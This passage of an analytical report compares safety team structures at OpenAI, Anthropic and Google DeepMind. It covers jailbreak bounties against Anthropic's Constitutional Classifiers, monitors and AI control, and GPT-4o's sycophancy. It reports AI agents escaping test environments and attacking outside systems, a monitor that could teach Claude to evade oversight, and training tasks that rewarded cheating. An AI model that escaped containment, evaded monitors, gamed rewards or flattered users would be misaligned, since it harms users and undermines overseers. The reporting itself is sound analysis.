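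In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree that separate senior staff are now responsible for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the senior staff all reported to Jain and called her "our head of safety", so she seems to lead the work under Glaese, though her appointment may still be temporary.

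The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of tests and attacked outside computer systems during the summer, and that an OpenAI spokesperson later linked this partly to a lack of measures for detecting misalignment. There is no public evidence that these events changed the reporting lines. News of the merger under Glaese came out before the main attack. The change to Preparedness came afterwards, but OpenAI described it as streamlining before a stock market flotation, according to Constantin.

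Robinson's departure in the autumn does not seem to have changed the structure either. Mint calls him the leader of Safety Systems but describes his work as safety transparency, including reports on new models, so he probably led a smaller group within Safety Systems. Robinson said that the problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule. If he is right, moving the same staff to a new manager will not do much to solve it.

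### Whether trust and safety lasted better

Trust and safety was the first of these groups to stop being a division with its own head, but its work continued. In 2026 OpenAI was still hiring people to investigate abuse and respond to emergencies. By then Superalignment, AGI Readiness and the mission alignment team were gone, and OpenAI and a newspaper disagreed about whether Preparedness still existed.

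Alignment research also continued. Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises an account of the company's safety staff that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, gave during the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. He listed an alignment team, a model policy team and others that carried out investigations. He said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but did not say how much. Board members have a reason to present the company's safety work favourably in court.

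Trust-and-safety work most likely lasted because OpenAI needs it commercially. The company cannot sell a chatbot to the public without dealing with fraud and reports of child abuse, whoever manages the staff. Customers would not notice for years if research on superintelligence stopped. However, commercial need does not explain why OpenAI disbanded the separate teams while continuing some of their research.

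The design of the teams may explain that better. Superalignment, AGI Readiness and mission alignment were each disbanded around the time their leaders left or took another job, and trust and safety stopped being a separate division after Willner left. A team that depends on one or two well-known people is easy to break up once they go. But some leaders may have left because executives had already decided to break up their teams.

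Personal conflict clearly mattered in May 2024. Leike said publicly that he disagreed with the company's priorities. Kokotajlo was already worried about the changing culture before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, Altman quickly returned, and three board members concerned with AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo said there was no turning back after that. Personal conflict is a weaker explanation for the other cases. Willner left to spend more time with his children, and Achiam stayed on for a while in a new post after OpenAI disbanded his team.

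## Anthropic's placement of researchers beside its safeguards staff

While OpenAI divided its safety work by how advanced the AI systems were, Anthropic set up a research team to work alongside its trust-and-safety staff. Those staff work in Safeguards, which covers policy, enforcement, threat intelligence, data science and engineering. In 2025, the Safeguards Research Team began working with them on both misuse and misalignment.

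Several Safeguards managers built their careers at consumer internet companies. Vinay Rao, a former head of Safeguards, had led safety work at YouTube, Airbnb, Stripe and Google (Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*). Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations, came from YouTube and the audio app Clubhouse (McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*). The head of threat intelligence built the trust-and-safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange (RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*). Mrinank Sharma, who led the research team, came to Anthropic after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford.

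His team started with nine other members. Their main subjects were jailbreaks, automated searches for weaknesses, and ways of monitoring models in use.

### Reporting lines

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whom the research team reported to. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the team would collaborate closely with the "broader Safeguards organization", which suggests that the team was part of it. But the announcement appeared on the Alignment Science Blog, and Jan Leike, whose Superalignment team OpenAI had dissolved, helped supervise the team's first large project. Some of the research direction therefore came from the alignment side.

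Job advertisements give some further evidence of where Anthropic places its researchers. In January 2026 the company listed a research job, *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards*, under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" alongside *Software Engineer, Safeguards*. It listed its alignment science job under "AI Research & Engineering". By April its careers page, *Join our team*, had the privacy job in the same list as jobs in alignment and in pre-training, the first stage of building a model.

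A new team called Safeguards Labs was also hiring that month. It tests safety methods on stored data and small parts of live traffic before they go into the product. One reposted copy of the job ad *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* places the job under "AI Research & Engineering", although another copy lists trust and safety, abuse and fraud among the relevant skills. Anthropic may have moved its safeguards research closer to the research department that spring, or it may only have regrouped the jobs to help applicants find them. It does not seem to have explained how Safeguards Labs relates to Sharma's team.

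Anthropic's Safeguards and Alignment teams remained largely separate. In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets separate goals for each and notes that many people will have to coordinate "across reporting lines". Its research page lists seven teams, including Alignment but not Safeguards.

Anthropic offers these researchers about as much as it offers alignment researchers. *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) lists $350,000 to $500,000, the same range as the alignment science job, and Safeguards Labs offers up to $850,000. Putting researchers beside enforcement staff therefore does not remove the pay gap between the two groups, and may make it more noticeable.

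### How written rules become a filter

The best-documented joint project is Constitutional Classifiers, a way of filtering what people ask Claude and what it answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a list of permitted and forbidden content. (Anthropic uses the same word for a separate document about how Claude should behave.)

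The work begins with the constitution, a list of what is permitted and what is forbidden. In the chemical weapons version, Claude may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help anyone acquire restricted ones. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones will block too many innocent questions. Writing the list takes a policy writer's skill at writing rules that others can apply and a weapons specialist's knowledge of which facts would help an attacker. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes earlier tests of this kind, in which Anthropic worked with experts who had decades of experience to decide what information is dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. In their statement of author contributions, Sharma and colleagues credit three people with expertise on the harms but nobody specifically with writing the constitution.

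Machine-learning engineers then turn the rules into examples. They use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The engineers translate and reword the examples so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. The paper credits six people with this step.

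This avoids part of the problem that Willner described with human raters. The engineers can also generate new examples if a rule changes. But the model may misread an ambiguous rule the same way every time.

Next the engineers train two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for Claude's answers. Claude writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and after each one the second classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

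Because the system never resumes a stopped answer, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Call the estimate after token *t* p_t. The researchers trained the classifier on a mixture of the two:

(1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p_1, …, p_t)

The researchers raised ω gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, because using the maximum from the start can make training unstable. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer with estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 stops at the third token, even if the next estimate would have been low again. This is specialised machine-learning work that an experienced moderator could not be expected to do.

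Someone must also choose the threshold. For the improved system, the researchers looked for settings that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals below limits of 0.5% to 5%, depending on the test. Finding the best setting within a limit is a technical task, but choosing the limit is a judgement of the kind trust-and-safety staff routinely make for other harms. The paper does not identify who chose these limits.

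### The 2025 results

Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the total is usually given as "over 3,000 hours". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

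Running this test took some trust-and-safety skill. The paper credits Clare O'Hara with supporting the bounty programme and reviewing reports. According to The Org's *Clare O'Hara*, she has worked in trust and safety at Anthropic since 2023 and previously did similar work at Clubhouse. She reviewed the reports with Scott Goodfriend, a member of the research team, which is the clearest case in the paper of the two occupations sharing a task.

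The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much too strict to sell. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

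The 183 people attacked the prototype, not the improved version. The extra refusals came from a filter for chemical weapons only and amounted to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, wrongful refusals rose to about 1.74%. People who asked about chemistry also got more refusals than other users.

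The classifiers did less well in a public trial that February. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to break a version guarding eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a method Anthropic judged universal.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial. The company pointed out that in ordinary use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the filter, investigate them and fix any weakness they had found. The trial therefore tested the researchers' part of the defence without the investigators' part, and the two together would probably have done better.

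### The January 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the filter needed. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. Then they added a quick first check, so that the exchange classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges.

The first check in the final system is a linear probe, which uses learned weights to calculate a score from the internal numbers Claude computes as it writes. Because Claude computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. About 5.5% of exchanges go on to the second classifier, and the final score combines both results. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals and some knowledge of how to use them, which is much more common among alignment researchers than among investigators.

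| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious bypasses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues say their final system uses 40 times less compute than their baseline, which is their own exchange classifier and uses 50% more compute than the 2025 design. Compared with the 2025 design, the new system uses about 29 times less.

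The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Testers found one bypass in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 3.7 expected at the 2025 design's rate of 13 in 695,000. If bypasses occur independently, the old design would do that well by luck about 12% of the time.

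A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. Unless hundreds of those exchanges were real attempts to get help with a weapon, most of the refusals were of innocent questions. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters, and deciding whom to trust also takes people who know how to vet customers.

The contributor list in the 2026 paper looks even more technical than the first. It credits fourteen people with work on infrastructure, one with helping to monitor classifiers in live traffic, and O'Hara with supporting the testing programme. It has no entry for policy or weapons expertise. Policy staff may have done work that isn't listed, and the 2026 system could build on rules that already existed. But the published evidence mostly shows researchers working with engineers, and much less with people who write policy or review cases.

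### Anthropic's case for working together

When it announced the research team, Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping the researchers close to Safeguards. They could help shape threat models, notice early signs of misalignment and choose the most pressing problems. They would also find out quickly whether their methods worked and gain experience putting safety techniques into a product.

The classifier project supports the claims about feedback and experience fairly well. A filter that refuses 44% of traffic might be an interesting research result, but it would be unusable in a product. The researchers also had to account for computing costs and for answers that appear word by word. A separate research team could have learned the same things if Safeguards had given it the data, but it would have had less reason to ask.

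Placing the two groups together may also help with recruitment. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the Safeguards team appealed to machine-learning experts with a "very high impact" opportunity to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. That pitch would attract people who might never apply for a job in trust and safety.

The usual argument for separating the two groups is that launch deadlines pull researchers away from long-term problems, and it applies to this arrangement too. Sharma's team worked on both long-term and immediate problems, but its two classifier papers are about protecting current products from misuse.

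### Harms that fit the method less well

Biological and chemical weapons are an unusually easy subject for researchers and safeguards staff to work on together, because both groups' threat models include people seeking to use such weapons, and both groups want Claude to refuse to help them.

The measure of success also suits weapons, because making one takes many steps and an attacker needs reliable answers to a long series of questions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the details for a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A harasser, by contrast, may need only one message to hurt the victim, and if a filter stops 95% of attempts, someone who makes 20 can expect one to succeed.

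Fraud is even harder to detect because the text itself may be harmless. An email asking a customer to confirm a payment could come from a bank or a thief, and no list of forbidden content can separate the two without information about the sender. To detect child sexual abuse images, Safeguards compares uploaded files with databases of known material, which requires no alignment research.

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI. The article mentions that people have used Claude for fraud and in attempts to write malware. Anthropic clearly employs people to deal with such cases, so Khlaaf's criticism is stronger if it is about where the company assigns its researchers,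 since the Constitutional Classifiers papers are about weapons.

One goal in the Frontier Safety Roadmap could expand the joint work. By January 2027, Anthropic wants a system that investigates patterns of misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks. To build it, researchers would have to learn what investigators look for. The investigators might be reluctant to help because the system is meant to automate much of their work.

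Anthropic has also had a failure that better classifiers could not have prevented. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening too weak to stop a dangerous applicant. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and staff who read 92 of those it flagged found no clearly concerning misuse.

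Anthropic had overlooked who was using the model and how they accessed it, which is where a trust-and-safety investigator would normally start. Although researchers and safeguards staff worked closely together, the gap went unnoticed for eleven months. There is no reason to think separate teams would have found it sooner.

### Sharma's resignation

Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, shortly after the second classifier paper came out, and posted his letter to colleagues on X. *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, published by The Decoder, reports that he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and said he had seen this in himself and in the organisation. He also warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or bioweapons (Hawley 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*).

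Many readers took Sharma's letter as a criticism of Anthropic. NDTV reports that commentators suspected a compromise on safety, and The Decoder connected his departure with the company's commercial growth. The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) argues that he was lamenting rather than accusing anyone. That reading fits the published passages better. In them, Sharma described pressure on people's values but did not identify a decision he opposed or a safeguard Anthropic had weakened.

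They also contain nothing about reporting lines or how researchers got on with enforcement staff. The pressure Sharma described could have included pressure to put product launches ahead of research, which would count against placing researchers so close to the product, but he did not write that it did. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public 'World In Peril' Warning*, he listed deploying defences against AI-assisted biological attacks among his achievements. That suggests he valued the chance to put his research into use, one of the benefits Anthropic had promised.

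### The temporary transfers of 2026

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the transfers were part of an effort that began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The transfers were therefore not a response to the incidents Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems.

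As far as the company's account shows, the 150 engineers joined neither group. The same effort affected Safeguards more directly by also temporarily moving researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved or what they did there.

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier closely resembles a filter for abusive users but monitors Claude instead, which supports Anthropic's claim that monitoring methods can serve against both misuse and misalignment. However, the company had to modify the classifier before using it in training, because the original version could have taught Claude to evade its monitors.

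The same account describes another problem, which people who have run moderation teams would recognize. Automated monitors flagged training tasks that rewarded cheating, and people reviewed the flags. Tasks arrived faster than staff could check them, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer. Anthropic's child safety analysts already check outside reviewers' decisions, so they have experience with this kind of problem, but the company has not said whether anyone asked them for advice.

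## Google DeepMind's separate teams for Gemini and for AGI safety

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also has separate teams for present and future models, but in 2024 it put them under one manager. That February it combined existing teams into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment to work on issues ranging from misinformation to AGI, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). Its head, Anca Dragan, was a Berkeley computer science professor who had worked for the self-driving car company Waymo. She would split her time between DeepMind and Berkeley, according to a TechCrunch report copied on cur.at.

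### The teams under Dragan

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described three teams. Gemini Safety did the safety training for the then-current versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Voices of All in Alignment looked for ways to make models respect differing values and viewpoints. AGI Safety and Alignment, which Rohin Shah now leads, was the lab's main team for technical work on existential risk.

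Shah's team was split into AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous abilities and led work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company should respond as models approach those abilities. Frontier Safety had so far worked mostly on misuse, so even the team for long-term risk spent some of its time on how people might abuse a model.

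The AGI team grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. In a comment under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a co-author put the team's size at 30 to 50 people, depending on whom one counted. If that is right, the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and had nearly doubled since.

### Google's trust-and-safety staff

None of these three teams polices users. Google has a central Trust and Safety team outside DeepMind, and in April 2024 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a note titled *Building for our AI future* that he had recently moved several responsibility teams into that team. He also announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind to be nearer to the people who built the models.

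Pichai did not say who wrote Gemini's content rules. Shah and his co-authors listed no trust-and-safety staff among their collaborators, although they had written with DeepMind's Ethics and Responsibility teams about persuasion and justified trust in AI assistants.

Dragan's organisation therefore brought together two kinds of model research but did not join alignment research to trust and safety. A Gemini Safety employee who trains a model to refuse a request has much more in common with Shah's researchers than with an investigator who closes accounts.

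Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026). Three engineers told Fortune that Google was partly absorbing the lab and that the lab was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

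Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the department that handles public policy and lobbying. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). An unsigned online summary, *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind*, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources and that the teams for model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the lab. Those teams probably include Gemini Safety and the AGI team, but the summary doesn't name them and is a weak source.

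| Group | Main work | Place in 2024 | Place in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment | Research on severe risks from future AI | DeepMind, under Dragan | DeepMind |
| Gemini Safety | Safety training of current models | DeepMind, under Dragan | Probably DeepMind |
| Responsibility | Assessment of Gemini's risks | DeepMind | Global affairs, according to press reports |
| Trust and Safety | Includes testing of AI products | Central Google | No reported change |

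Some employees feared that the responsibility team would lose its independence and its access to new models, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports. Losing access seems the more serious worry, because Pichai had brought responsibility staff into DeepMind two years earlier precisely to put them near the people building the models. The team could become more or less independent. Assessors outside the lab have less reason to please the people who want to release a model, but a department that represents Google to governments has its own reasons to prefer favorable assessments.

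The move also makes it less clear who is responsible for what. Shah's team runs tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons too, and Google has not publicly explained how the two groups divide that work.

### How the AGI team chooses its projects

In a hiring post in February 2025, Shah wrote that the team generally did not assign people to topics. Members could work on what they liked if they convinced him that the project could plausibly make AI safer and found enough colleagues to join them. Frontier Safety assigned rather more of its work. Shah guessed that his views determined about half the team's priorities, though he called that number completely made up.

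He had once thought that the team should take on whatever seemed most important, but by 2025 he preferred research that DeepMind would eventually want to put into practice, or that only a large lab could do because it needed the best models or a lot of computing power. He had become more likely to suggest that members pursue other ideas with outside collaborators or through the mentoring scheme MATS. About ten members did a substantial amount of mentoring, and in a year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced some 25 papers.

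People who enforce rules have much less freedom than researchers to choose what they work on. An analyst who receives a report of child abuse cannot put it aside because another question seems more important, or pass it to a student. Gemini Safety's staff probably fall somewhere in between, because they can choose among training methods but have to meet the model's launch date.

Shah describes different schedules for the two kinds of testing. He told Rob Wiblin, a host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, that before every launch DeepMind checks whether the new model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence, and that it will not launch a model that does badly enough. He is less keen on tying tests for dangerous abilities to launches, because deadlines encourage tests that are quick to run. He thinks AI progresses smoothly enough for the lab to test an earlier model and leave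 a safety margin.

That argument works for what a model can do, but less well for what it tends to do, which Shah accepts can change a lot between versions after small changes in training. Separating the AGI team from the launch schedule may therefore give it time for better tests of ability, but somebody still has to examine the finished model's behaviour before release.

### Whom the team hires

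The 2025 post required fairly little knowledge of the field. Applicants did not need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment, or to have a plan for solving it. Engineers did not need a doctorate, and scientists could show equivalent skill in other ways. Interviewers looked for an understanding of the basic motivation for alignment and an ability to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet. They might ask whether an AI assistant that learned how its developers were training it would try to manipulate the process. Applicants who did not know the technical term for this could ask what it meant.

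By July 2026 the team also wanted applicants to share its concern about AGI. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring!*, wrote that its members were "bought into the idea that AGI might come soon" and that it could threaten humanity's existence. They advised applicants without relevant job experience to explain why they wanted to move into work on extreme risks. A fraud investigator who understood the case for alignment but thought extinction very unlikely could have met the 2025 description, but would fit the 2026 one less well, even with the programming skills.

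Members of the team do not have to be pessimists, however. Shah himself thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default outcome, and Farquhar and Shah say that members disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan. They believe a shared mission lets the team coordinate "in ways that other teams struggle to". This is an advantage if colleagues need to trust each other's judgement about which projects matter, but a shared mission may also make it harder for them to notice an assumption they all share.

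Farquhar and Shah admit that because the team concentrates on much more capable future systems, it has probably been late to useful work on present ones, such as research on how a language model comes to adopt a particular character, or persona. An admission like this in a recruitment post deserves some weight, although they made it partly to attract people who share the team's preference.

### From ideas to implementation

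In the same interview, Shah said that his team mostly knew what it needed to do and that the harder part was implementing it. Wiblin recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, though Play Podcasts lists it under 2 June 2026, so it describes the lab before the summer's changes.

Shah first explains that Google has to produce a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements. Gemini must follow instructions, answer quickly and speak many languages as well as behave safely. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly make another worse. For example, researchers might add training examples that improve safety, find that the model has become worse at something unrelated, and have to remove the examples.

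Filters outside the model are easier to change, and engineers can aim them at particular prompts. But a safeguard that combines a reading of the model's internals with software around the model requires several teams to cooperate. Anthropic built a fairly similar safeguard, a classifier that uses an internal probe, and having researchers alongside its Safeguards staff may have made that easier.

As a result, Shah wanted more people who would do the obvious thing and finish it, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. In practice, that meant more software engineers. By July 2026 the team expected even its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, and warned that most applicants who chose not to use AI coding agents would fail its engineering interviews. It had also become somewhat less flexible about whom it hired because it had taken on more ongoing work.

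Some of those duties look increasingly like trust-and-safety work. The team expects to rely soon on "control", which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. Shah described giving an AI agent only the permissions its task requires, while a monitor reads its reasoning and sends suspicious cases to a person. Someone will have to review those cases, and reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The July post does not require experience running a review queue. DeepMind's security team was also hiring engineers for control, so part of that work belongs to another group.

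A researcher with a new idea needs to convince Shah, but to get a safeguard into Gemini, the team has to convince colleagues responsible for speed, cost and quality that the safeguard will not make their work worse. Shah advised outside researchers to describe exactly what a company should do and why it would not harm anything else the company cares about, and his own team presumably has to do the same.

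Advances in AI capabilities may do more than good safety research to change these colleagues' minds. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about existential risk and other safety questions, and asked what had changed their views. Shah recalls that all but one named an advance in capabilities, such as GPT-4.

### What one head can settle

The AGI safety team has no veto over a launch. If Shah thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Dragan, who can recommend to her superiors that Google not release it. Pichai can overrule them. Shah considers this arrangement healthy. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information and does not want to treat the company as an opponent.

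Dragan's position makes this route more useful. By December 2025 she was co-leading Gemini's post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves, so an alignment researcher's proposal could reach someone with power over the product in very few steps. As far as is known, Leike had no such manager between his team and OpenAI's product staff. But Dragan was now also responsible for Gemini's quality and for delivering it on time, so she would have to weigh the team's warnings against her own deadlines. It is unclear from Shah's description whether she still ran the whole safety organisation.

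Separating the teams has preserved a group of researchers who can think several years ahead and still contribute to the current model. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, much longer than the ten months that OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted. The team may have survived more because the founders were interested in AGI safety than because of how the company is organised. If so, Hassabis's departure as chief executive is a better test of the team's security than anything that happened before it.

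A shared head does less to close the gap with trust and safety. Shah said that a year or two before the interview, outsiders were citing jailbreaks as proof that companies could not align their models, when DeepMind "hadn't even tried" to prevent jailbreaks. It did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry, and it understood safety as protecting users from unintentional harm by the model. It has since begun to defend against jailbreaks. People who had spent years dealing with scammers might have been more worried, because a scammer can do plenty of harm with a mediocre model. But Shah was describing DeepMind, and Google's central Trust and Safety team may have been looking for such abuse all along.

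### How little outsiders can see

Nearly everything known about working in these teams comes from Shah and his colleagues in AGI safety, and much of it from posts meant to attract applicants. Gemini Safety and Google's trust-and-safety staff seem to have given no comparable account, and they might describe the relationships between the teams quite differently.

The posts are most believable where they admit problems. Shah conceded in 2025 that not everyone with a say at Google takes AGI safety seriously, that urgent matters sometimes push it aside, and that bureaucracy occasionally blocks things for silly reasons. He thought none of this reduced the team's productivity much, and supported that with a rough comparison of paper counts at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which he called a very dumb baseline. He also praised the team's culture, but remarked that everyone says this, and he published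 no figures on how many people leave.

Official safety reports reveal little more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the Gemini 3 Pro report for leaving out results, including those of a cybersecurity test that DeepMind had used to conclude that the model was below its danger threshold. Shah replied that the test was still under development and that the purpose of such a report is to record a formal decision, not to let readers check it. He would rather give outside auditors enough access to judge the evidence themselves. Auditors could also find out whether warnings from Trust and Safety investigators ever reach the people who train Gemini, which Google has not made clear in anything it has published.

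## Chatbot users in distress and a policy lead's move to alignment research

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more eager to please, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

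### What OpenAI trusted before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked useful on their own. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

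An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better.

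Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it when the company compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

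The user trial was a weaker check than it may have seemed. OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, in such trials, and it had just started using the same kind of rating in training, so the model should be expected to do well in them.

OpenAI also did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some sensitive subjects such as suicide. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress. The threats that trust-and-safety staff usually worry about could therefore delay a release, but several that interest alignment researchers usually could not. The company had people researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not yet include their work.

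After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would announce even small updates.

### A failure in both threat models

An alignment researcher can recognise the April update as an ordinary case of a model learning to win approval instead of doing what its designers wanted. Nobody attacked the system or tried to misuse it. The update was also misaligned by Christiano's definition, because OpenAI had said in writing that it did not want this behaviour.

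A trust-and-safety worker is more likely to start with the user who was harmed. Someone who has stopped sleeping and believes strangers are following them may ask ChatGPT whether this is true, and a model that tends to agree could make them more frightened. Closing an account is a usual remedy for abuse, but here it might do more harm than good because the account belongs to the person at risk.

An alignment researcher would want to change what training rewards, while a trust-and-safety worker would want to notice when a user is in distress and get them help. OpenAI did some of both in 2025. It retrained its models, and it also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break.

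OpenAI's researchers had proposed those reminders much earlier. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a study that OpenAI's safety researchers carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, because lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

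The researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion made no progress for months, until reports appeared of how badly some users had been affected. Trust-and-safety and alignment staff seem to share this problem more than they conflict over it, since neither group can change the product without persuading the people who run it.

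### How many users show signs of distress

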